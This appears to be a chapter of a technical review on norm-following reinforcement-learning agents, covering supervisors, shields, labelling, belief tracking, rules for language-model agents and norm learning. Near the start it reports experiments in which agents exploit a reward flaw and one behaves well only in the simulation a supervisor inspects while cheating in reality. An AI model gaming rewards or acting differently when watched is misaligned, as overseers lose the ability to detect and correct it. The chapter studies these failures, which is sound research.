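Researchers had suspected that whether an algorithm ignores the filter depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy, like Empirical Sarsa, yet ignores the filter as Q-learning does. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws Langlois and Everitt's diagram of the problem to show that the agent chooses its action without observing how the supervisor will modify it.

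In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10 per cent of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns one point more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor ends the task and the agent loses 3 points. The table shows the policies that resulted from all 100 training runs of each algorithm, with the average rewards that follow from these numbers.

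| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8 points. With Q-learning, the supervisor catches the agent nearly every time. With Empirical Sarsa, the agent chooses the simulation, where nobody interferes. With evolution strategies, the agent behaves well in the simulation and cheats in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the lowest reward arguably preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

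Ignoring interference is not always better. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The agent drank the whisky under the two algorithms that had left the off switch alone and avoided it under the two that had disabled the switch. With Q-learning, a designer can sometimes get both right by choosing which action the program records. Recording the action the agent performed makes Q-learning ignore the interference, which suits the off switch. Recording the action the agent intended makes Q-learning treat the interference as part of the environment and take it into account, which suits the whisky.

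### Filters with exceptions

If a norm has exceptions, a learner that adapts to the filter has an incentive to make those exceptions apply. Suppose speeding earns a tram 3 points, waiting until it is late loses it 1, and a filter blocks speeding unless the tram is late. With Empirical Sarsa, the tram learns that leaving on time is worth 0, because the filter will slow it down, and that waiting is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so it waits. If Q-learning has the correct values for the unfiltered task, leaving on time seems to be worth 3, so the tram leaves on time and the filter keeps it within the speed limit.

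But Q-learning may never find those values. Langlois and Everitt's proof requires the agent to perform every action in every state again and again, but a filter that runs from the start of training never lets the tram speed while it is on time. The estimate for that action therefore stays at its arbitrary initial value. If that value is 0, Q-learning also teaches the tram to wait.

One solution is to train the agent first and add the filter afterwards, as Neufeld and colleagues did with Pac-Man and the original supervisor. The agent then cannot learn to exploit the exceptions, because it never experiences the filter during training. However, its Q-values, like the park robot's, include reward from later actions that the filter will block. Empirical Sarsa would correct the Q-values to reflect the reward lost to the filter, but the agent would then also learn where it loses less.

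An agent that never learns to comply is also dangerous if somebody switches the shield off. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas observed this in the random grids where agents had to have a more than 75 per cent chance of avoiding every coin. Some agents trained behind a shield and updated their policies only to increase expected reward. They never took a forbidden action during training, but the probability that their policies would satisfy the obligation without the shield fell as training went on, to below 20 per cent on average.

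This happened for certain initial guesses about the rewards, probably because an agent that overestimated the reward in a forbidden cell could never correct its guess, as the shield kept it out. Even an accurate guess would have drawn the agent towards the coins, since they earned points.

The designer can leave the shield on permanently, which takes computing power at every step, or train the policy itself to comply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas recommend training with the alternating gradient, but agents trained that way still fell short of the threshold on average, so most designers would want to keep the shield as well.

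## Connecting norms to what the agent perceives

Shields, penalties and supervisors all need information about which facts currently hold. The drone can obey a ban on entering the playground only if it can identify which places are playgrounds. In nearly all experiments so far, a labelling function supplied this information without error, because the designer of the test environment wrote the function. A robot in a real park has a camera instead, and somebody has to connect the camera's output to the words in the rule.

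### From positions to "eating"

For the supervised Pac-Man agent, the game's program supplies the position of every object, and the translator turns part of this data into facts. It omits the walls because an earlier component has already removed moves into them, and it omits the food because no norm mentions food. The "in range" rules then connect the facts to the ban on eating ghosts.

For a robot with a camera, turning pixels into facts would be the hardest part. But the supervisor can miss a violation even when every fact is correct, as in the accident where Pac-Man and a ghost reached a power pellet together. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3), the pellet is at (2,4), and a blue ghost, not yet scared, is at (2,5). The prover derives that the ghost is in north range, but the rule against moving north also requires the ghost to be scared, so the supervisor permits the move.

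Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts unethically because it cannot recognise that the act is unethical. The facts were true when the translator read them, but the move itself changed them. A rule that anticipates the change would close the gap:

pelletToNorth, inNorthRange, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North

The translator would then have to report power pellets, which it currently leaves out. Neufeld and colleagues instead added a "danger" norm that covers four points in one maze, whereas the pellet rule would work in any maze.

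### Pac-Man learns from the screen

In their deep-learning experiments, Neufeld and colleagues also trained agents on pictures of the game instead of the 83 hand-picked features. A program converts each picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a third of its height and width, and stacks two consecutive frames so the network can detect movement. Three convolutional layers then pick out visual patterns. The network combines their output with the current state of each automaton to estimate the Q-values.

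The table compares DQN agents trained on features with DQN agents trained on pictures.

| Norm | Violations per game, features | Violations per game, pictures | Games won, pictures | Average score, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 0.0089 | 0.0009 | 88.1% | 837.4 |
| Vegetarian | 0.053 | 0.10 | 89.8% | 1176.1 |
| Hungry | 0.12 | 0.14 | 65.2% | 1260.5 |

Without norms, the picture-based agents ate 3.65 ghosts per game. Training on the vegan rule removed almost all of these violations. The vegetarian rule was harder because Pac-Man must tell the ghosts apart, and scared ghosts turn very pale orange or very pale blue. Converting the pictures to greyscale probably made these colours harder to distinguish. Results for the hungry rule varied between training runs. The best policy won 85.8 per cent of its games and missed the deadline in 7.4 per cent.

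The pictures replace only the features. The automata still receive correct labels from the game, so during training the agent loses points for exactly the ghosts it was forbidden to eat. For the hungry rule, the labels also matter after training, because the automaton's state shows whether Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost and two frames of the game usually don't. An agent trained on the vegan rule could probably play without labels, because its automaton stores nothing useful about the past.

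Neufeld and colleagues want to add a component that recognises the labels, but warn that its mistakes would lead to missed and unwarranted penalties. Unwarranted penalties can do far more damage than missed ones. For example, the vegan rule penalises eating a ghost by 1637 points. If the component misses 5 per cent of eaten ghosts, the average penalty is still about 1555 points, far more than the 200 that a ghost earns.

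Suppose instead that the detector raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of steps. Pac-Man then loses an average of about 33 points per step to false penalties, whatever he does. Without discounting, if he wins in 100 steps, he earns about 950 points but loses about 3270 to these penalties, a net loss of about 2320. If a ghost catches him after ten steps, he loses only about 840 points in total. The agent would therefore learn to die as soon as possible.

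### A detector that misses one case in twenty

Norms that apply across several time steps are more sensitive to missed events. Suppose a delivery robot that has driven through mud must clean its wheels before it enters a building. This is an achievement obligation with the violation specification ◇(mud ∧ (¬clean U indoors)). The automaton for this specification starts in Idle and moves to Pending when the robot drives through mud.

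On each delivery, the robot crosses 20 stretches of path, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being muddy. The detector misses 5 per cent of muddy stretches and never raises a false alarm. It reports no mud at all on about 14 per cent of deliveries. If the automaton treats these reports as correct, it stays in Idle and the robot drives straight in, with muddy wheels on about one in ten of these deliveries.

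The robot can do better by keeping a belief, which gives each automaton state a probability. After every step, it updates the belief as follows:

new belief in u = Σ (old belief in u′) · (probability of the labels L), summed over every u′ and L for which the automaton moves from u′ to u

If the detector reports nothing, the probability that the stretch was muddy anyway is:

0.1 · 0.05 / (0.1 · 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.0055

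After n stretches without a report, the belief in Pending is therefore 1 − 0.9945ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent after 10 stretches and 10.5 per cent after 20. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for cleaning its wheels and 50 for bringing mud indoors. Cleaning is worthwhile once the belief exceeds 4 per cent, which happens at the eighth stretch. On a delivery with no reports, a robot that relies only on its detector loses 5.2 points on average, while one that tracks the belief cleans its wheels and loses 2.

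A belief also helps with false alarms, which are common when the event itself is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. A sensor detects the machine 99 per cent of the time when it is there, and stays silent 99 per cent of the time when it isn't. Even so, when the sensor reports a coffee machine, the probability that there is one is only:

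0.99 · 2 / (0.99 · 2 + 0.01 · 106) = 0.65

If a supervisor had an equally good playground detector and operated in a town with equally few playgrounds, about a third of its alarms would be false.

### When the errors are linked

The mud calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent. Suppose instead that the detector works perfectly on 95 per cent of days and misses all mud on the rest because its lens is dirty. It still misses 5 per cent of muddy stretches overall, but after 20 stretches without a report, the probability of muddy wheels is 27 per cent instead of 10.5.

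Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study this problem in reward machines, which are automata that issue rewards in response to events, much as restraining bolts do. They compare three ways of tracking the automaton's state:

- **Naive:** The agent takes the detector's best guess at each step as the truth.
- **Independent belief updating:** The agent updates a belief with the formula above.
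- **Temporal dependency modelling:** A neural network with a memory estimates the automaton's state directly from everything the agent has observed.

In one test, a car has to drive past a traffic light to collect a package and return home. It loses points for running a red light, but its camera only faces forward. With the naive method, the car often reversed through the junction. It could not see the light while reversing, and the light was red less than half the time, so the best guess was always that it had not run a red light. With either of the other methods, the car waited for the light to turn green.

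But independent updating failed when the same uncertain fact came up repeatedly. A mining robot had to bring gold to a depot and could not distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. If a cell has a 30 per cent chance of containing gold, digging there twice should leave the probability of having gold at 30 per cent. Independent updating raises it to 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²), so the robot kept digging in the same place.

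A cleaning robot made a similar mistake. It had to finish three chores in a kitchen, each with a one in three chance of already being done. While the robot waited outside, its belief that a given chore was done rose to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or 98 per cent after ten. It often didn't enter the kitchen at all. If a norm requires an agent to make sure something is safe, an agent with this flaw could become confident of compliance just by waiting.

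Independent updating also can't always correct a mistaken belief that a norm was violated. Suppose a drone assigns a 50 per cent probability to being over a playground, and a clearer view later shows that it never was. The belief in a violation should fall to zero. But if the automaton has no transition out of its violated state, independent updating can never reduce that belief. Li and colleagues prove that, when the agent can't observe the full state, neither the naive method nor independent updating can always reach the correct belief, even with an ideal detector. Temporal dependency modelling can always reach it with such a detector.

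It also performed well in all four test environments, about as well as an agent that received the true labels. But Li and colleagues trained most of its networks on 2000 episodes labelled with the automaton's true states, and each new automaton needs its own network. They warn that some transitions may be too rare for the network to learn. This is a serious limitation for norms because violations are the transitions that matter most, and a well-behaved agent seldom commits them.

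Parac and colleagues remove another assumption by having the agent learn the automaton from unreliable labels. They still assume that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended, that it can judge each event from that event's sensor alone, and that the reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 if the task is unfinished. When 90 per cent of a sensor's detections were correct, the agent solved all three office tasks about as well as an agent that started with the right automaton. An earlier method that treats labels as certain did much worse as soon as they became unreliable.

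When detections were 80 per cent reliable, the agents did well on tasks that required visiting up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five. The chance that five independent detections are all correct is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the agents had few clean examples to learn from.

In one test with several unreliable sensors, the learned automaton worked better than the correct one. With the correct automaton, small probabilities of false detections accumulated until the program treated the task as finished and ended the episode too early. The estimated probability of a violation could rise the same way over a long shift in which the robot did nothing wrong.

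### Learning the symbols from verdicts

A detector usually learns from thousands of individually labelled pictures. Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo show in *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences* that a network can learn with much less labelling. It receives an LTLf formula and sequences of pictures, and a person or program labels only whether each whole sequence satisfies the formula.

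The method first translates the formula into an automaton. For each picture, a neural network assigns every symbol a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The automaton's states also have degrees of truth, which the program calculates by replacing "and" with multiplication, "not a" with 1 − a, and "a or b" with a + b − ab. Every step is a smooth function, so the program can trace an error in the final verdict back to the pictures.

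Take the formula □¬grass and two pictures to which the network gives "grass" degrees of 0.1 and 0.8. The degree to which the sequence complies is:

(1 − 0.1) · (1 − 0.8) = 0.18

If the correct verdict is that the sequence complies, the error is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. Training lowers both degrees, but it pushes 4.5 times as hard on the second picture, which contributed more to the wrong verdict. Over many sequences, the network learns which pictures show grass.

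Umili and colleagues tested this on 20 standard formulas, using images of handwritten zeros and ones. The network learned to recognise the digits with high accuracy, and classified whole sequences better than a network that was not given the formula. In a second test, an agent had to collect a pickaxe and a gem and then reach a door without touching lava. The training data came from only 40 episodes of 30 steps each, and the reward at each step served as the label. The network learned to classify the sequences but could confuse the pickaxe with the gem, because the agent may collect them in either order.

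This confusion is a general limit of the method. If swapping two symbols never changes whether a sequence satisfies the formula, the network cannot learn from the verdicts which symbol is which. Sometimes the verdicts stay the same only if several swaps are made together. Suppose a builder must place brick 2 before brick 0, and brick 3 before brick 1. Swapping only bricks 0 and 1 changes the rule, but swapping bricks 2 and 3 as well leaves it the same. The network may therefore identify all four bricks correctly or all four wrongly.

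The vegan rule has the same symmetry, because it forbids eating either ghost. A network that learned its symbols from verdicts on this rule could swap the blue and orange ghosts without making an error. If an engineer later permitted eating the blue ghost, the agent might eat the orange one. An engineer who plans to edit the rules would therefore need to test the symbols separately, or train them on rules that treat the ghosts differently.

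Later work connects this idea to reinforcement learning. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) combines a reward machine that has probabilistic transitions with a network that gives each symbol a probability. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) describes how to write such a machine as matrices, which makes it easy to train together with the network. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to learn to label observations without being given a label for each one. It picks one symbol for each observation, so only one can be true at a time. That would be awkward for a ban on stopping on the road, which depends on both what the taxi is doing and where it is.

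Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace the labelling function with formulas in the automata that apply directly to the agent's observations. Their agents did as well as those using ordinary reward machines. This approach suits observations such as coordinates, where a formula can define a playground by its boundaries. Writing a formula that recognises a playground from a photograph's pixels would be much harder.

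### Rules for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model writes text and calls tools, such as programs that send emails or delete files. *ShieldAgent* (2025) proposes a shield for such agents and states some of the shield's rules in LTLf, so that it can check the agent's sequence of actions against them.

Suppose an agent must not delete files before the user confirms. The obvious formula is ¬delete U confirm. But in the definition that *ShieldAgent* uses, "until" requires the second event to happen eventually. An agent that never deleted anything, and so never asked for confirmation, would violate the formula. The engineer should write:

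□¬delete ∨ (¬delete U confirm)

The checker also has to recognise both events. A call to a tool named "delete_file" is easy to detect, but the agent could instead overwrite the file or run a script that removes it. The engineer needs constitutive rules that count these actions as deletion, just as Pac-Man's supervisor needs rules that count a move north as eating.

Confirmation is harder to detect because it may appear only in the user's words. A second language model could read the conversation and supply the label. Li and colleagues tried something similar in the traffic-light game by showing GPT-4o a picture and asking for the colour of the car's cell. Using GPT-4o's answers, the naive method and independent updating tracked the automaton's state nearly as accurately as they did using a network trained for the task. But naming a colour is much easier than deciding whether "fine, do what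 you like" gives permission to delete a folder.

Small error rates add up here too. If the checker mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary messages for a confirmation, and its errors are independent, a conversation of 50 messages has a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one false confirmation. The formula then allows every later deletion. The engineer can limit the damage by requiring a new confirmation for each file. The engineer can also avoid interpreting text altogether by accepting only a button click, which the program can record exactly.

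## Learning norms from demonstrations, sanctions and violations

An agent that can recognise a playground or a deleted file still has to know which norms it is subject to. In the systems described so far, an engineer wrote the norms and at most revised them by hand after reading violation reports. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, argues for having agents learn norms instead, because people have too many to program in advance and because norms vary between cultures and over time. An agent can learn them from what people do, what they punish, and records of how they judged particular cases.

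### The shortcut nobody takes

Suppose a robot watches ten people walk from one corner of a park to the opposite corner. Crossing the lawn takes two minutes, the path takes three, and the street around the park takes six. All ten people take the path. If they want to save time, something must be keeping them off the lawn.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that the robot already knows the walkers' reward R, which here is −1 per minute, and that people choose better routes more often. Under a set of constraints C, the probability of a route ξ is:

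P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ violates no constraint in C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the routes that C still allows. Each added constraint makes Z(C) smaller and the remaining routes more likely. The best single constraint therefore removes the set of routes with the highest total probability without removing any route that somebody took.

| Constraint | Lawn | Path | Street | Probability that all ten take the path |
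|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 1.7 in a million |
| No lawn | 0% | 95.3% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| No street | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 2.0 in a million |

The robot concludes that the lawn is off limits. If it then banned the street as well, the path's probability would rise to 100 per cent, because banning everything that nobody did maximises the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. They measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the predicted routes from the observed ones. Here it is −ln P(path), which is 1.33 without constraints and 0.05 with the lawn ban. Banning the street could reduce it by only 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1 used in their main results, so the search stops.

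If the street took five minutes instead of six, banning it would improve the fit by 0.13, and the robot would wrongly conclude that people may not use the street. The robot would also miss a real ban on a six-minute detour. In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the bottom right corner would want to do that.

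Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They had first estimated the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, to separate the new constraint from the walkers' existing preferences. The method located the obstacle but also marked three cells where there was none.

However, the method does not distinguish norms from obstacles. Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for both a speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine's maximum acceleration of 4 m/s². A car with a stronger engine could accelerate faster, but it would still not be allowed to exceed 100 km/h.

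The method also requires demonstrations without violations. If one of the ten walkers crosses the lawn, the data have zero probability under the lawn ban, so the robot has to reject the ban. Banning the street would improve the fit by only 0.01, so the robot learns no constraint, even though nine of the ten walkers kept off the lawn.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the method to environments where chance affects the outcome. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same formulation and looks for constraints under which the best policy respects the same limits as the demonstrators'. These need not be the constraints the demonstrators had in mind. According to the title of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), such methods learn the set of states from which the agent can no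 longer avoid failure. That set depends on who is demonstrating. A lorry has to start braking further from a cliff than a bicycle does, so a constraint learned from lorries would keep a bicycle further from the edge than necessary, while one learned from bicycles would let a lorry brake too late.

### Treating the usual as obligatory

Scheutz and Little use a much simpler rule in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. If all the demonstrators who reach a state take the same action there, that action is obligatory. If they take different actions, each is permitted. Every other action is forbidden until somebody demonstrates it.

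They tested the rule in a simulated supermarket with 12 norms, including bans on shoplifting and on bumping into people. The demonstrator was a Q-learning agent trained with penalties for violations. From 1000 of its trips to the shopping baskets, the learner derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 relevant positions. These obligations left it so few choices that it reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its own training, whereas an ordinary Q-learner needed more than 1000 episodes to do so. It also committed no violations while learning. A Q-learner practising a full shopping trip could commit more than 50 in one early episode.

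Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the "obligatory" action may only be the most efficient one. The same confusion affects the general duties that a second program derived by comparing two full shopping trips. From the places both shoppers had visited and what had changed between them, it inferred that a shopper must at some point hold a basket, put something in it, pay, and be at the exit. Paying is a real duty in the simulation, but putting something in the basket is not, because a customer who finds nothing she wants does nothing wrong by leaving with it empty.

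### Norms that people sometimes break

The norm inference method that Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, compare with reward learning can cope with occasional offenders. It searches for short formulas of linear temporal logic with a low value of:

Viol(observed behaviour) − Viol(random behaviour)

Viol is the discounted number of time steps that must be removed for the behaviour to satisfy the formula. Suppose each walk through the park counts as one step, and one walker in ten crosses the lawn, whereas a random walker would cross it a third of the time. The score for "never cross the lawn" is then 0.1 − 0.33 = −0.23, so the norm is still a candidate even though some walkers violate it.

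However, the method compares the walkers with people who choose at random, not with people in a hurry. "Never take the street" scores 0 − 0.33 = −0.33, better than the real norm's score, and "always take the path" scores −0.57. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that their method may attribute norms to demonstrators who only pursue rewards, because the formula can still predict what they do. Prediction is enough for imitating the walkers, but a robot that finds the path blocked needs to know whether it may use the street.

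Kasenberg and colleagues argue for learning formulas instead of rewards because many norms depend on the past. In their example, a robot must care for a patient exactly when the patient's last signal was one of consent. At each step, the patient has a 10 per cent chance of giving consent and a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing it, and the robot's state shows the signal only when it occurs. They gave 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. In all 500 trials, the resulting policy took the wrong action in 30 to 70 per cent of steps. A designer could add the patient's current wishes to the state, but would have to know that the norm depends on them. With a formula, the automaton stores the patient's current wishes.

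When norms conflict, a learner also needs to know how much each one matters. The planner behind the vacuum-cleaning robot required the norms and their weights in advance. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz still take the norms as given but infer the weights from behaviour. Kasenberg describes the algorithm as adjusting the weights to bring the policy with the lowest expected violation cost as close as possible to the observed policy, again measured by KL divergence.

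A few observations may leave the weights very uncertain. An apprentice that watched the vacuum robot wait three steps for the puddle to evaporate could conclude only that damage weighs more than 2.97 times as much as one step of dirt. A weight of 3 would fit that observation, but an apprentice with that weight would vacuum up a puddle that took four steps to evaporate, because the penalty for waiting would then be 3.94. The apprentice would have to see the robot face a longer wait to narrow the range.

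### Becoming more confident of a rule

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that assign a probability to each possible norm. The agents assume that everyone follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests, and they update the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever someone acts.

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a norm forbids taking apples from other agents' land. An agent next to such an apple would take it 80 per cent of the time without the norm and 10 per cent of the time with it. Each time the newcomer sees an agent leave such an apple, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. After four such observations, the newcomer is 96 per cent sure of the norm. If an agent then takes an apple, the odds fall by a factor of eight and the probability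 drops to 73 per cent, so the newcomer still thinks the norm probably exists.

In the experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents who ate apples, cleaned a river and followed five norms. One norm required agents in the cleaner's role to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30 per cent polluted. The learner considered 68 candidate norms and accepted those with a probability of at least 95 per cent. It learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from rewards alone need millions.

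The learners also accepted many norms that did not exist. After 300 steps, they had accepted 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms they accepted were real, or about four real norms and nine false ones. That share had fallen with more observation, from 47 per cent a quarter of the way through. Some false norms overlapped with real ones without matching them. Others came from situations that never arose. For example, the cleaner kept river pollution from ever exceeding 55 per cent, and learners concluded that nobody may move when it is above that level.

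The learner made the opposite error with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, inferring that the duty did not exist when it was just hard to meet. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the learner's final confidence in the duty was only 40 per cent.

Duties were also harder to pass on. In another experiment, six agents died one after another and newcomers replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the duties disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. A duty applied only to agents in a certain role, so newcomers had few chances to see anyone perform it. Every ten steps, the agents in this experiment also chose again which uncertain norms to follow, and they often gave up halfway through a duty.

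### What the group punishes

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents never punish each other, but the two researchers point out that sanctions could serve both as evidence that a norm exists and as a reason to follow it. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) study agents that learn norms from sanctions in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*.

In one of their games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half the agents prefer red and the other half green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent's colour shows which colour it last planted, and it may turn grey after eating. Agents can zap each other. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards takes 10 points from it.

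All agents receive a record of every opportunity to zap somebody, with what the potential zapper saw and whether it zapped. Each trains a classifier on this record to predict what the group would punish, and then receives an extra reward:

- +α if it zaps somebody and the classifier gives disapproval a probability of at least 50 per cent
- −β if it zaps somebody and the classifier gives a lower probability
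- 0 if it does not zap

In the main experiments, β was twice α. Over 20 runs, agents with the classifier planted more of a single colour than agents without it, and the leading colour averaged above 50 per cent. They also received more reward. The number of zaps did not noticeably change, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they zapped.

The agents learned what the group punished, whether or not the rule was good for them. In some runs, they happened to plant more blue berries early on, began to punish deviations, and settled on blue, which none of them preferred. The evidence of approval and disapproval was also ambiguous. Agents zapped rivals to get to a berry first, and this was recorded as disapproval, while every missed opportunity to zap was recorded as approval, even if the agent was busy eating.

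Groups enforce some rules that have no direct benefit, which researchers call "silly rules". In a 2022 experiment by Raphael Köster and others, agents had to learn to avoid a poisonous berry whose effects were delayed. Punishing agents that ate it helped, and also punishing those that ate a certain harmless berry helped more, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules. Many of the norms that emerged among Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners were also silly. A newcomer can learn from sanctions that both berries are taboo, but it can't learn from them which taboo it should break when food runs out.

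### Recorded verdicts

Norm mining is the extraction of norms from texts or data on behaviour. Alcaraz reviews about 15 years of this work and notes that learners that only watch are safe but may miss a prohibition if everybody complies with it. Learners that experiment can discover the prohibition, but only by breaking it several times. Texts avoid both problems but are hard to interpret. One tool in the review extracts norms from discussions of software bugs with 74 per cent recall and 73 per cent precision.

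Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO needs more than a list of norms, because its judge also considers arguments for exceptions. The ARIA algorithm (for "argumentative rule induction") extracts these from a table of past cases and verdicts:

1. It treats every possible fact about a case, such as "the pedestrians are crossing legally", as an argument.
2. It starts with a graph that contains only the verdict, such as "save the first group".
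3. It searches through larger graphs by adding attacks between arguments, and prefers those that get the fewest verdicts wrong. If two graphs do equally well, it prefers the one with fewer attacks.
4. To judge a new case, it keeps only the arguments that match the facts and checks whether the verdict survives the attacks on it.

On six standard datasets, ARIA's accuracy averaged 91.5 per cent, against 89.5 per cent for a support vector machine, a common classification method. ARIA's lead comes entirely from a heart disease dataset on which the support vector machine did badly. On the other five, the support vector machine averaged 95.9 per cent and ARIA 93.9. The datasets cover subjects such as votes in Congress, wine and medical diagnoses, so they test how well ARIA classifies data but not how well it learns norms.

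A seventh dataset consists of 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. ARIA predicted 98.4 per cent of the test cases correctly. A second version, in which arguments can also support each other, was equally accurate. Both versions would save two people crossing legally rather than five crossing illegally. Only the first version can reverse this verdict, depending on the number of children involved. The two graphs therefore contain different exceptions, but they are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

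### Three reasons to stay off the grass

The walkers in the park may avoid the lawn because a rule forbids walking on it, because they dislike wet shoes, or because a hedge blocks the way. All three reasons would produce the same ten walks, so a robot can't tell from the walks alone which one is true. The difference matters because the robot may have no shoes or be able to get through the hedge, but a rule could still apply to it.

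*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour never determines a reward uniquely, however many demonstrations there are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, two kinds of change to the reward leave the best behaviour the same. The first gives the agent points for being in a state and deducts the points it can expect to receive in the next. The second changes the reward only where the demonstrator never goes. A successful prohibition keeps people away from such places, so its penalty is hard to estimate.

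Every method must therefore make an assumption about acts that nobody performs.

| Method | If nobody does something | If one person does it |
|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | forbidden if it would have been tempting | permitted |
| Scheutz and Little | forbidden | permitted |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | more probably forbidden, the more tempting it is | less probably forbidden |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | no evidence | depends on whether others punish it |

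None of these assumptions lets a learner distinguish a permitted action from a prohibited one that nobody has tried. If no child has brought a kite to the park, Scheutz and Little's learner would infer that kites are forbidden. Scobee and Sastry's would do so only if its model predicted that people would want to fly them.

Different kinds of evidence can rule out different explanations. If walkers still avoid a lawn after gardeners remove its hedge, the hedge was not the reason. If they shout at somebody who crosses the lawn, they probably don't avoid it just to keep their shoes dry. But a shout is also ambiguous, since they may be objecting that the person walked through somebody's picnic.

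### Exceptions and repairs

Exceptions are harder to learn than the norms they limit, because the relevant situations are rare. Suppose people may cross the lawn when the path is flooded, which happens on one day in a hundred. A robot that watches for 100 days has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no flood. If it does see people cross the lawn on a flooded day, that day may also be a Sunday in the school holidays, and the robot cannot tell which fact made crossing permissible. A learner that used Scobee and Sastry's method and considered only unconditional bans would have to drop the ban on the lawn altogether.

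Contrary-to-duty obligations apply only after a violation. Scobee and Sastry require demonstrations without violations, which excludes every case that could reveal these obligations. Scheutz and Little's learner has a related problem if bad luck takes it to a state that no demonstrator visited. It treats the state as forbidden and has no information about how to leave. Scheutz and Little suggest that more general duties, such as paying before leaving the shop, could guide it back.

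Even when violations occur, behaviour may not show what kind of norm applies after them. A borrower who regularly returns library books late and always pays the fine behaves the same way whether or not paying makes up for the delay. The librarian's later treatment of her might show the difference, but a classifier that sorts acts only into approved and disapproved could not represent a breach that payment makes less bad. It also could not represent that the white fence at an inland cottage breaks the rule less badly than a green one.

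A norm that works well suppresses the violations from which it is learned. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training their classifiers after 50 million steps. In a second game, where agents had to clean up pollution, the classifiers continued to train, and the group's earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. One possible explanation is that once punishment had suppressed an offence, the classifiers received no new examples of it and stopped recognising it, so the offence returned. Another is that agents still zapped cooperators by accident, and the classifiers learned to label cooperation as punishable.

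A person can also tell the agent about an exception directly. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes a program called SocialBot, which updates its norms when users state new ones that conflict with earlier ones, and can add exceptions to them. It answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which covered every kind of conflict its designers had defined. If someone thought of floods before the first one happened, telling the park robot about them in one sentence would save it months of observation.
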